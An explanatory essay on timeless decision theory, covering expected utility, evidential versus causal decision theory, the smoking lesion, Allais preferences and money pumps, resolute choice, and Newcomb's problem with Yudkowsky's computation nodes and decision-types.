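# Timeless decision theory's picture of choices as fixed functions of an agent's values

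## What it means to call a choice a function of values

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice, the study in philosophy and economics of how an agent, meaning anyone or anything that deliberates and acts, should choose given what it believes and wants. Its main source is Eliezer Yudkowsky's long paper *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. Yudkowsky treats a choice as the output of a computation, much as 12 is the output of adding 7 and 5, and advises an agent to choose as if determining that output everywhere the computation runs. Some readers went much further, reasoning that if a person's choices are computed from that person's values, and the values hardly change, then perhaps the person in effect made all those choices long ago, by coming to trade one good for another at a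 certain rate.

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a rival to TDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August. He was responding to Yudkowsky's scattered remarks because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon. Readers later called Dai's theory updateless decision theory (UDT). Yudkowsky posted a short summary of TDT within a week of Dai's post and the full paper in 2010. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares replaced TDT with functional decision theory (FDT). MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announces a companion paper, describes FDT as TDT's successor and a generalization of UDT.

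Despite its name, timeless decision theory doesn't depend on a physics without time. It requires only that a computation, given the same input, produce the same output on Tuesday as on Monday, and someone who thinks the passage of time is real can accept that. Yudkowsky does also defend a physics without time, and in *Timeless Physics* (2008) he recalls reaching one of his arguments for it while working on his decision theory, which was then unpublished.

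### Beliefs, utilities and one small sum

Decision theorists usually describe an agent by her beliefs and her utility function. Her beliefs are the probabilities she gives to the ways the world might be. Her utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that reflects how much of one thing she would give up for another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses an example about holidays to show where utilities come from. A traveler likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. To measure how far apart these options are for her, we ask what chance of Cardiff would make a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as attractive as a sure trip to Bangkok. Her answer might be three in four. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, the lottery's expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility weighted by its probability, is 1/4 ×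 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Bangkok's utility is therefore also 3/4.

Only the relative spacing of the numbers matters. Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5 would describe the same traveler, since on either scale the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. That ratio is her utility trade-off, the rate at which she exchanges one valued thing for another. She will give up a certain trip to Bangkok for a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam if the chance of Amsterdam is at most one in four.

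### Two rules for choosing

To choose between acts, an agent works out the expected utility of each one and takes the highest:

EU(a) = Σ P(o, if a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o runs over the possible outcomes, and U is the utility function. Almost all the disagreement is about how to read the "if". An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news if she learned she had done it. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility.

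The two rules usually agree, but they lead to different choices in the smoking lesion problem, an old thought experiment that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. In its imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent values smoking at 1,000 and avoiding cancer at 1,000,000. For the calculation, we can also assume that 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers carry the lesion.

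The EDT agent asks what each act would tell her. Smokers escape cancer 10.8% of the time, which makes smoking worth 108,000 + 1,000 = 109,000. Abstainers escape it 89.2% of the time, so abstaining is worth 892,000, and she abstains. The CDT agent reasons that smoking can't give her a lesion she doesn't have. Whatever her chance of cancer is, it is the same either way, so smoking comes out ahead by exactly 1,000 and she smokes. (Some refined versions of EDT smoke as well.)

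These two agents want the same things in the same proportions and agree about every fact of the case. As Yudkowsky points out, the EDT and CDT formulas serve the same ends but use different probabilities. So a utility function and a full set of beliefs don't yield a choice without a decision procedure, which is the rule or computation that turns them into one.

### Writing the choice as an output

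A function, in the mathematical sense, is a rule that pairs each input with exactly one output. Addition is a function of two numbers. Give it 6288 and 1048 and the answer is 7336, this week and next week, on any calculator that works. Yudkowsky and Soares use this very sum to explain how they think of a decision. An agent's decision procedure takes in beliefs and goals and gives out an act, and on the same input it can't give one act today and another tomorrow. In symbols,

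choice = f(beliefs, utility function, options)

where f is the decision procedure.

The agent can still make different choices in different cases. Suppose the traveler must choose between a firm ticket to Bangkok and a standby ticket that takes her to Cardiff if there is room and to Amsterdam if there isn't. In every row below, she follows the same procedure, which is to take the ticket with the higher expected utility.

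| Her chance of getting to Cardiff on standby | Her utility for Bangkok | Expected utility of standby | Her choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.80 | Standby |
| 70% | 0.75 | 0.70 | Bangkok |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.80 | Bangkok |

The function f stays the same in each case while its inputs change. The first and second rows differ only in a belief, and the first and third differ only in a utility. If the airline withdrew the standby ticket, the options would change and she would fly to Bangkok whatever the odds.

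An agent's choice can be a fixed function even if the agent flips a coin to decide. A second announcement from MIRI, also titled *New paper* (2017), treats the random number as one more input, so the act is fixed once the coin's result is given.

In the formula above, the utility function is an input, so it can vary. Dai instead makes it part of the code of a program S, which receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output. Both notations are legitimate, but a reader with Dai's in mind will take "the function is fixed" to mean that the values are fixed too. Under the formula above, the same phrase leaves open whether the values vary. I suspect a fair amount of the confusion about choices as fixed functions of values starts with this difference.

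### Three claims that sound alike

People who describe choices as functions of values may have any of three claims in mind.

Calling a choice a function of values can mean that a fully specified agent has only one choice open to her. On this view, which can be called the determination claim, her beliefs, utility function, options and decision procedure together fix a single output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports as standard the view that beliefs and desires completely determine what an agent chooses, but adds that it is "not uncontroversial". The claim is close to true by definition for an agent defined as a function, but it remains an open question whether a given agent, such as a human being, fits that description.

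Calling a choice a function of values can also be a way of giving advice. Yudkowsky's one-sentence version, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), is "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement." This advice doesn't follow from the claim that an agent's values determine her choice. A CDT agent also computes an act from beliefs and utilities, and Yudkowsky and Soares write out her procedure as an equation, just as they do for FDT, so both agents' choices are equally determined. When a CDT agent imagines choosing otherwise, she changes only her act and its effects, whereas an agent who follows the advice changes everything that depends on her procedure's output. That may include something a predictor did yesterday after working through the same procedure, as in Newcomb's problem. To follow the advice, an agent must consider outputs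 that her procedure, as a matter of logic, will never give, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to do that.

The remaining claim is that a real person's values are fixed, so that person's choices are already made. The claim that values are fixed needs its own support, because neither the determination claim nor the advice implies anything about how long a utility function stays the same.

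The claim that the traveler's choice is "already made" makes better sense as a remark about her policy, a complete plan that gives an act for every observation she might make. Her values alone don't determine a list of her future acts, since with the same values her choice flips when the airline's odds move from 80% to 70%. Her policy is to go standby if the chance of Cardiff is above three in four, and otherwise to take Bangkok. That one trade-off settles what she will do at every figure the airline could quote. The idea that a person chooses once, by having certain rates of exchange, is at its most attractive here.

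UDT and FDT also evaluate policies. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* defines a UDT agent as one who carries out the policy that looks best by the beliefs she held before she observed anything. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise prefer a version of FDT that compares whole policies. In both theories, though, the agent has to work out the policy, and how good it is depends on a utility function that the theory takes as given.

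The traveler's single number can play this role only if it exists and stays constant. It may not exist. A utility function can represent someone's preferences only if she can rank any two options, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people may not always be able to do so. Its example is a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think rationality doesn't require a ranking in such cases, and a person without one has, to that extent, no exchange rate to hold constant.

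Different standard thought experiments test different parts of the three claims. In some, the agent's wants stay constant, and the question is whether she should decide act by act or all at once, or whether she still decides anything when the output is fixed. In others, a drink or the passage of twenty years will change what she wants. The fixed-values claim is about real people, so it also has to be checked against evidence about how they change.

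### New wants, new information and two kinds of consistency

Value change is a change in what an agent wants for its own sake, and it is easy to confuse with learning. If the traveler's figure for Bangkok drops from 0.75 to 0.4 between spring and autumn, she may have read that the monsoon will keep her indoors. In that case she still wants warm evenings outside, but has learned that Bangkok is a poor way to get them. Or she may have stopped caring about warm evenings, which would be value change.

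The drop in the number looks the same in both cases because "Bangkok" is a coarse description that combines what she wants from a trip with what she expects the trip to be like. If the outcomes are described in full, including the weather, the monsoon report changes her probabilities, while losing the taste for warm evenings changes her utilities. A rough test is to tell her that the forecast was wrong. If the number for Bangkok returns to 0.75, her values probably never changed.

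Decision theorists call an agent dynamically consistent if she chooses, when the time comes, what she would earlier have wanted to commit herself to. Such an agent never needs to guard against a foreseen change in her own wants. Yudkowsky takes the idea from the economist Robert Strotz and illustrates it with Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he expects the Sirens' song to make him steer for the rocks. The earlier and later Ulysses have different priorities, so the conflict between them comes from the utility function.

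A broken resolution can also come from the decision procedure. According to LessWrong, CDT and EDT agents will sometimes turn down a bargain they would have endorsed beforehand, even though what they want hasn't changed. A broken resolution is therefore weak evidence of value change. The person may still want what she wanted when she made the resolution, but be following a decision rule that handles promises to herself badly.

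An agent is reflectively consistent if she doesn't wish she had a different decision procedure. This concerns only her procedure, so she could be reflectively consistent and still expect her tastes to change. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent is not reflectively consistent, because by CDT's own standard she should, given the chance, rewrite herself to stop using CDT in future dilemmas. They consider this a strong objection to CDT. Some defenders of CDT, including the philosopher James Joyce, accept the result and hold that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time.

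TDT has a problem case too, which a commenter raised under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. In a tournament, each player submits a program, and the programs meet in pairs and either cooperate or defect. The opponents run TDT and know what kind of program the player has submitted, but can't tell whether they are facing it or another TDT program. The commenter argued that they would cooperate regardless, so a CDT program would defect against them and score 6, while a TDT program would score 5. Even a TDT agent would then want to submit a CDT program. Yudkowsky replied that he had designed TDT for problems in which other parties respond directly to what the agent chooses, whereas these opponents respond to how the agent's choice depends on theirs.

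## The Allais gambles: why an agent might decide everything once

The traveler's single exchange rate settled what she would do at every figure the airline could quote. Many people have no such rate, even between two sums of money. The economist Maurice Allais showed this in 1953 with choices between gambles, and Yudkowsky works through a version with these four:

- A pays $2,500 with a chance of 33 in 34, and otherwise nothing.
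- B pays $2,400 for certain.
- C pays $2,500 with a chance of 33 in 100, and otherwise nothing.
- D pays $2,400 with a chance of 34 in 100, and otherwise nothing.

Many people prefer B to A and C to D, and both preferences sound sensible. Someone who picks A passes up a sure $2,400 and may win nothing. With either C or D she will probably win nothing, and a 33% chance feels much like a 34% chance, so she may as well try for the larger prize.

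But C is a 34% chance of playing A, since 34/100 × 33/34 = 33/100, and D is a 34% chance of playing B. A person with these "Allais preferences" wants the risky gamble while she doubts she will get to play, but switches to the safe one once she knows she will.

No utility function produces this pattern. If we set the utility of $0 at 0, preferring B to A means that

U($2,400) > 33/34 × U($2,500)

and preferring C to D means that

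33/100 × U($2,500) > 34/100 × U($2,400).

Dividing the second line by 34/100 gives 33/34 × U($2,500) > U($2,400), which contradicts the first line. Ordinary caution doesn't explain the pattern either. Someone who cares little about the last $100 can prefer B to A, but then she should also prefer D to C.

### Two pennies

Yudkowsky turns the four gambles into a game. At noon he rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and the player gets nothing. Otherwise, he checks a switch at 12:05. If it is set to Y, he pays the player $2,400. If it is set to X, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays her $2,500 unless the die shows 34.

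The switch starts at Y. At 11:59, Y amounts to D and X amounts to C. The player prefers C, so she pays a penny to move the switch to X. If the die then shows 20, she is sure to reach 12:05, so X now amounts to A and Y to B. She prefers B, so she pays a second penny to move the switch back to Y, where it started. If the die had shown 35 or more, the switch would no longer have mattered, and she would have spent one cent for nothing. In either case, she ends up poorer than if she had left the switch alone.

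Between 11:59 and 12:01 she learned how the die fell, and nothing else about her has to have changed. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, points out that the player in a similar game keeps her original preferences throughout. If someone asked her at 12:01 whether she would rather have C or D, she would still say C, even though those gambles are no longer on offer.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute players

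The player who loses two pennies is a naive chooser. At each moment she does what looks best to her then, assuming she will later carry out the plan she now prefers. In 1955 Strotz contrasted naive choosers with those who foresee their own changes of mind, and the economist Peter Hammond developed the idea in the 1970s.

That second player is a sophisticated chooser, who reasons backward from the end of the game. She knows at 11:59 that if the game goes on she will want the switch at Y, so a penny spent on moving it to X would be wasted. She leaves the switch alone and keeps her penny, but she ends up with D when she would rather have had C.

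Suppose that for an extra dime she can lock the switch at X before noon. She pays if she prefers C to D by more than the price. She ends up with C minus eleven cents, although she could have had C for a penny by moving the switch and leaving it there. Thoma and Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, both build their cases on this kind of offer because it takes money even from a player with perfect foresight. According to Yudkowsky, the philosopher Edward McClennen saw such strategies as second best, because people who must pay to bind themselves do systematically worse than people whose preferences never reverse.

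McClennen's alternative is the resolute chooser, who decides at 11:59 that she wants C, pays a penny to move the switch, and turns down the offer to move it back. She gets the gamble she wanted at the lowest price available. Yudkowsky agrees that she does better than the sophisticated chooser, but thinks it is better still to decide in a way that gives the same answer at 11:59 and 12:01, and so needs no resolve.

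### The axiom that does the work

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function if her preferences satisfy four axioms. She must be able to compare any two gambles (completeness), and her preferences must not run in circles (transitivity). No outcome may be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity). Allais preferences can satisfy these three axioms.

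They break the fourth axiom, independence. Take any gambles L, M and N, and any probability p between 0 and 1. Independence requires that

L is at least as good as M if and only if a p chance of L with N otherwise is at least as good as a p chance of M with N otherwise.

In the penny game, L is A, M is B, N is getting nothing, and p is 34/100. In Thoma's more everyday example, if you would rather play for a 10% chance of a pitcher of beer than a 20% chance of a pint, hearing that tonight's game may be canceled shouldn't change that preference.

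Hammond's 1988 argument for the axiom is probably the best one. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that argues for dropping the axiom, reconstructs his reasoning from two conditions: the agent carries out the plans she makes, and at each point she considers only what can still happen. Suppose a player meets both conditions and prefers B to A. At 12:01 she faces A or B, so she wants the switch at Y. Since she does what she planned, Y must also have been her plan at 11:59, so she preferred D to C then. Her ranking of C and D therefore has to match her ranking of A and B, as independence requires.

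A player might argue that she never broke the axiom, because getting nothing after passing up a sure $2,400 is a worse outcome than getting nothing in a long shot. If so, A contains an outcome that C doesn't, and the contradiction in her utilities disappears. But if the game went on and she had left the switch at X, she would also feel that regret at 12:05. If she foresaw this at 11:59, she would have a reason to leave the switch at Y, and there might be no reversal to exploit. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that if outcomes may include feelings and context without limit, no behavior could count as a violation. Thoma answers more simply that we can imagine someone who cares only about money and still has Allais preferences.

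### From one switch to a whole life

Yudkowsky's game leaves the player three complete plans.

| Plan | What she holds | What she pays |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch at Y | D | Nothing |
| Move it to X and keep it there | C | One penny |
| Move it to X, then back to Y if the game goes on | D | One penny, or two if the game goes on |

The last plan gives the same prizes as the first and costs more, so nobody who prefers more money to less would pick it from the list. Players end up with it by choosing one step at a time. They can reliably avoid it by choosing once from a list of complete plans and then following the plan they chose.

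Benja Fallenstein took this idea to its limit in a 2012 essay, "Why You Must Maximize Expected Utility", which *On The Independence Axiom* discusses at length. Fallenstein imagines a genie, a perfectly rational AI that chooses on your behalf among giant lookup tables. Each table is a policy covering every situation that could ever arise, so the genie chooses only once, much as a UDT agent does. If you have a utility function, it and your starting beliefs determine which table is best, and the only step left is to look up the entries.

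Fallenstein also defends independence by analogy with evidence. If one result of a test would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave it as likely as before, you should already think it more likely than you do. The noon roll is like a test of where the switch should be. A high roll makes the setting irrelevant and a low roll makes Y better, so the player should favor Y before the roll.

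*On The Independence Axiom* accepts this reasoning for a genie that surveys all possible histories from outside time, but denies that an agent living through a sequence of bets must be like that genie. This concedes too much, because even the genie could have Allais preferences. It would pick the table with the switch at X, follow it, and never pay twice. The case for independence depends on comparing X and Y separately for each result of the roll. A defender of Allais preferences rejects that comparison and judges the whole distribution of possible results at once.

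So the penny game shows only that an agent with Allais preferences can avoid the loss by deciding once and keeping to her decision. An agent who satisfies independence gains nothing here from deciding everything in advance, because at 12:01 she will still want what she planned at 11:59. That may not be true in problems where someone predicts her policy.

### Keeping the preferences and keeping to the plan

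Some philosophers and economists think Allais preferences can be rational. According to Thoma, Lara Buchak holds that a rational agent may give extra weight to how badly a gamble could turn out, as long as the agent never prefers an option that is worse in some circumstances and better in none. McClennen and the economist Mark Machina add that such an agent can avoid losses by being resolute.

Gustafsson replies by asking what the resolute player wants at 12:01. If she still prefers Y but leaves the switch at X, she acts against her own preference at the moment of choice. Or she may prefer X now that she has made her plan, a version Thoma attributes to McClennen and Machina. Gustafsson objects that a player who has to replace her preferences to escape a loss has not defended the ones she started with. He also rejects the idea that she could value keeping to the plan for its own sake. If her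 reasons for making it at 11:59 no longer apply at 12:01, he sees no reason for her to care that she made it.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle raises a similar problem for resolute choice without involving any odd attitudes to risk. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you will already have the money or not, so drinking will gain you nothing. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier say that it is rational to drink if you did well to adopt the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) reports no widespread agreement with them, and some philosophers reject their view because it implies that drinking is rational.

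Thoma thinks replies like Gustafsson's use the wrong standard of rationality. On her view, a choice is rational if it serves the agent's desires about outcomes, such as having more money, and preferences between gambles aren't a separate standard. At 12:01 both X and Y are reasonable ways to pursue money, so it isn't irrational for the player to leave the switch at X, even if she would normally prefer Y. Paying for the lock is irrational, because she ends up with less money however the dice fall. But she can avoid paying by being resolute in this one game, without giving up her Allais preferences elsewhere.

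I think this is the better side of the argument, at least for a single game. But Thoma herself notes that if the agent treats her whole life as one long game, the difference between adjusting her preferences for the occasion and having preferences that satisfy independence seems to disappear.

### Reversals and changed values

A player in the penny game can satisfy independence at every moment and still lose both pennies if her values change. Suppose she is bold at 11:59, prefers A to B and therefore C to D, and pays a penny to move the switch to X. At noon she becomes more cautious, so she now prefers B to A and pays another penny to move the switch back. Her preferences satisfy independence both before and after noon, because independence governs only how they fit together at one time. The game can seem to support fixed values, since she loses money by wanting one thing at 11:59 and another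 at 12:01, but independence allows her values to change as often as every day.

Her two pennies show that changing one's values can cost money, but they aren't evidence that people's values stay fixed. People also reverse preferences that are unrelated to the Allais gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes experiments suggesting that people often prefer a larger, later reward when both rewards are far off, then switch to the smaller one when it is close. Its example is a worker who always intends to save for retirement but always spends the money. If the worker foresees this, as a sophisticated chooser would, she may do well to join a scheme that takes savings out of her pay and penalizes withdrawals.

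Thoma's conclusion is an even bigger problem for anyone hoping to derive fixed values from the theory. She finds that independence can be justified only to agents who already want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. The argument for independence therefore can't establish stability, because it relies on it as a premise.

*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) raises another objection to resolute choice. An agent who chooses one plan for her whole life can provide for anything she might learn, but she ranks the plans by the values she has when she chooses. Pettigrew describes someone who prefers a life of friends and volunteering to life as a parent, but knows that he would prefer being a parent after adopting a child. If he had resolved on a plan for his whole life beforehand, he would have to keep following it after the child arrived, even where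 it served only his old values.

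## Newcomb's problem: one computation run in two places

Unlike the penny game, Newcomb's problem includes someone who predicts what the player will choose and fills a box accordingly. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969.

The player faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or box B alone. At seven this morning, a Predictor studied her. If it expected her to take only box B, it put the million inside, and if it expected her to take both, it left box B empty. Then it went away. She chooses at eight, knowing all this and that the Predictor correctly predicts 90% of the people who take one box and 90% of those who take two.

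Yudkowsky usually imagines the Predictor as a superintelligence from another galaxy that has never made a mistake, but 90% accuracy might not require a superintelligence. He would be skeptical, though open to persuasion, if he heard of a human who could predict that accurately after an hour's conversation.

If we treat dollars as utilities, the averages are:

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

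Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

For a Predictor with accuracy q, the two choices tie when

q × $1,000,000 = (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000,

which gives q = 0.5005. Above 50.05%, people who take one box do better on average, so the Predictor needs to be only slightly better than a coin. Even so, philosophers remain divided. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, 39% favored taking both boxes and 31% favored taking one.

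### The case for taking both

A CDT agent accepts these averages as a record of how people fare, but she doesn't choose by them. The Predictor has gone, and nothing she does at eight can change what is in box B. If box B is full, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking box B alone. If it is empty, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking box B alone. She is $1,000 better off with both boxes in either case, so she takes both.

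This reasoning relies on the dominance principle, under which you should prefer one act to another if you would prefer it whether or not some condition holds, and your choice can't causally affect whether it holds. Without the clause about causes, a student could argue that she shouldn't study because, whether she passes or fails, she will have had a nicer week if she doesn't.

The argument doesn't depend on how likely box B is to be full. If the CDT agent puts that chance at p, taking only box B has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes has an expected value $1,000 higher.

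But p matters as soon as someone offers her a bet. Yudkowsky adds a third button, which takes both boxes and also stakes $100 on box B being full, paying $500 if it is. Suppose the Predictor filled the box for 63 of the last 100 players and the CDT agent sets p at 63%. She expects the bet to gain her 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215. But she is taking both boxes, so a 90% accurate Predictor will have filled box B only 10% of the time, and the bet loses $50 on average. If she first forecasts her own choice and lowers p to match, she will refuse the bet but still take both boxes.

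Dominance also recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem, and most people who favor taking one box in Newcomb's problem agree that the agent should smoke. Nozick challenged them to explain the difference between the two cases. Yudkowsky's first answer compares what a CDT agent would do with advance warning in each case. If she learned about the boxes before the Predictor decided whether to fill box B, she would bind herself to take only that box, because doing so would cause the Predictor to fill it. She would have no reason to bind herself to abstain from smoking if she learned about the lesion in advance, because her resolution could not remove it.

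### A node for the computation

TDT agents compare their options on a causal diagram, a network in which arrows run from causes to effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard method for predicting an act's effects from such a diagram. In this method, called "surgery", you erase the arrows leading into the act, set the act to the value you are considering, and follow the arrows leading out.

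In an ordinary diagram of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's state of mind at seven to the Predictor's forecast, and another runs to her choice at eight. A CDT agent intervenes on her choice, which cuts the arrow into it. The choice then has no connection with the forecast, so the chance that box B is full stays at p whatever she chooses.

Yudkowsky uses an example of two calculators to argue that the ordinary diagram is missing something. One is in Mongolia and the other is on Neptune, and both are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both but haven't worked out the product. A reliable source tells you it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a 50% chance.

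Under the rules of causal diagrams, if neither of two events affects the other and you know everything about their common causes, your remaining uncertainty about one must be independent of your remaining uncertainty about the other. That would give a 25% chance that both screens show 669,186 and a 50% chance that they disagree. A ticket that paid $100 if the screen in Mongolia showed 669,186 and the one on Neptune showed 669,168 would then be worth $25. Yudkowsky points out that you wouldn't pay ten cents for it. He repairs the diagram by adding a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen.

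He then treats a decision the same way. Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer. Just after seven, the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings, run the copy to see which boxes it takes, and fill or empty box B accordingly. Andy makes his own choice at eight. Someone who had examined Andy completely at seven, but hadn't worked out what he would do, would still expect Andy and the copy to make the same choice. So the diagram needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with one arrow to the copy's choice and another to Andy's.

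The new node represents uncertainty about a result that appears in two places. It has no date, any more than 678 × 987 does, so the arrow to the earlier choice doesn't stand for a signal into the past. Yudkowsky says he isn't claiming that abstract computations exist somewhere and push on physical objects.

### The procedure and its formula

A TDT agent facing the 90% accurate Predictor reasons as follows.

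1. She draws the causal diagram and adds a node for the output of her own decision computation. One arrow runs from it to her act at eight and another to the Predictor's forecast.
2. She fills in what she knows about her own starting state, including her beliefs and desires, so that her choice gives her no further evidence about them.
3. She sets the output to "one box" and works out what follows from it. The Predictor has a 90% chance of having forecast one box, so box B has a 90% chance of being full, and she takes only that box. This is worth $900,000.
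4. She sets the output to "both boxes" and does the same. This is worth $101,000.
5. She returns the better output and takes only box B.

In the third and fourth steps, she changes only what depends on the output. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) explains why with an example from Gary Drescher. An agent chooses among several numbered acts, each worth as many points as its number. She knows that she always picks the best act, and she finds that act 7 is worth 7. She then supposes that she picks act 6. Since she always picks the best, it seems to follow that act 6 is worth at least 7, which is false. Surgery prevents this mistake because she no longer reasons backward from the output to the calculation that produced it.

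Yudkowsky's 2010 paper gives formulas for EDT and CDT but describes TDT's procedure only in words. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives a formula for TDT. The "if" in the expected utility sum means something different in each of the three theories. Below, "do" marks surgery, and C is the output of the agent's decision computation.

| Theory | Expected utility of act a | One box | Both boxes |
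|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Σ P(o given a) × U(o) | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| CDT | Σ P(o given do(a)) × U(o) | p × 1,000,000 | p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 |
| TDT | Σ P(o given do(C = a)) × U(o) | 900,000 | 101,000 |

EDT and TDT agents get the same numbers here, but they act differently in the smoking lesion problem, where an EDT agent abstains. In a TDT agent's diagram, an arrow runs from the output of her computation to her smoking, but none runs from the output to the lesion. The lesion is just as likely whichever output she supposes, so she smokes, as a CDT agent does. If the lesion works by giving people a taste for smoking, she already knows from her taste what she would have learned about the lesion from her choice.

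### Does the extra node settle the matter?

The procedure can seem to assume its answer, since taking one box wins once you stipulate that the forecast changes with the act. Yudkowsky replies in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* that anyone who accepts the story about the calculators must also accept the extra node, because the rules of causal diagrams require it.

That is a good reason to draw the node, but it doesn't show that an agent should intervene on it when deciding. A CDT agent could draw the same diagram, use it to forecast what other players will find in box B, and still cut the arrow into her physical act when she decides. Yudkowsky says that people can use his diagrams without accepting his decision procedure.

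He objects that the CDT agent then imagines an incoherent world. When she supposes that Andy takes one box while the copy still takes two, she supposes that one computation has two results, as if 678 × 987 had a different value on Neptune. A TDT agent also has to imagine outputs her computation will never give, but she doesn't yet know which ones those are.

A defender of CDT can propose a test in which some outside force that the Predictor couldn't foresee presses the button for one box. If box B was empty, the player gets nothing, just as the CDT agent expected. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) describe the general version of this experiment in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. To estimate the probabilities CDT needs, you would assign acts at random to similar agents, in a way the Predictor couldn't anticipate. To estimate the probabilities EDT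 needs, you would watch what happens to similar agents who choose for themselves.

Both experiments would work but give different numbers, so neither can settle which number a player should use to choose. Yudkowsky accepts that all three theories are unfalsifiable in this sense, because they disagree about acts the agent doesn't perform. But he claims TDT has the advantage that an agent who tries the other option once out of curiosity gets what she predicted. A CDT agent who expects an empty box and takes only that box will probably find a million dollars.

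### Decision-types and Gloria

Yudkowsky also gives an argument for taking only box B that needs no diagrams. He calls the sort of choice an agent makes in a given problem her decision-type, such as "takes only box B" or "takes both boxes". Her decision-type depends on what she actually does when the time comes, whatever she may have resolved earlier. He illustrates the difference with a rabbi he knew who avoided a red light by driving through a gas station, and who thought this was fine as long as he meant to buy gas when he turned in. Yudkowsky says an intention like that would not fool the Predictor.

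In an action-determined problem, the only thing about the agent that affects the outcome is what she has already done. A decision-determined problem also lets the outcome depend on her decision-type, and therefore on choices she has yet to make, but on nothing else about her. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined. The player's decision-type affects the outcome at seven, when the Predictor acts on it, and again at eight, when she takes one box or two. The Predictor's 90% accuracy doesn't change this, because chance may affect the outcome as long as the odds are the same for everyone of a given type.

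Nozick's original version doesn't quite qualify, because his Predictor left box B empty for anyone it expected to choose by tossing a coin. The payoff therefore depended on how people chose as well as what they chose.

Even if everyone on record who made the same choice got the same outcome, a problem may not be decision-determined. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Everyone who took the first was sick for a week, and the few who took the second were sick for a month. But the second vaccine causes only a day's illness in people with a certain gene, and by coincidence none of them has tried it. The outcome depends on a person's genes as well as their choice, even though nothing in the record shows it.

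Gloria is Yudkowsky's ideal agent for decision-determined problems. She knows exactly how the problem works, calculates the average payoff of each decision-type, and makes the choice that goes with the best one. In Newcomb's problem, taking only box B averages $900,000 and taking both boxes averages $101,000, so she takes only box B. She always has the decision-type she wishes she had, and no other agent can do better on average in problems of this class.

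A one-boxer need not believe that her choice causes box B to be filled. She is choosing the type that does best. A CDT agent named Randy, who shouts that she would be a thousand dollars richer with both boxes, may conclude that she does believe it. He chooses the act that adds most to whatever is already there.

Yudkowsky defined Gloria to have a perfect record, so the record is less impressive than it sounds. She also gives no guidance on problems outside her class or problems she doesn't fully understand. He offers TDT as a general theory that agrees with Gloria wherever she applies, and with CDT on action-determined problems.

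### Why the hour doesn't matter

Gloria's calculation doesn't depend on when she makes it. She assigns $900,000 to "one box" and $101,000 to "both boxes" whether she first hears of the problem at six, before the Predictor studies her, or at eight, when the money is already in place. If the payoffs depended on when she decided, they would depend on something besides her decision-type, and the problem would no longer be decision-determined.

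When a CDT agent learns of the problem can change her payoff by nearly a million dollars. At six she would bind herself to taking one box if she could, but if she first hears of the problem at eight, she takes both. Gloria takes one box even without advance warning or a way to bind herself.

Yudkowsky argues that a CDT agent who could make lasting resolutions would resolve to do whatever Gloria would do on all such problems. His earlier article, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, gives a reason to doubt this by pointing out that a CDT agent who rewrites herself at seven would adopt TDT only for cases that her new code can physically affect. If a Predictor studied her yesterday, she expects that resolving today to leave box A behind will cost her $1,000. She therefore resolves to act like Gloria only with Predictors who study her after the rewrite, and keeps taking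 both boxes from those who studied her before it.

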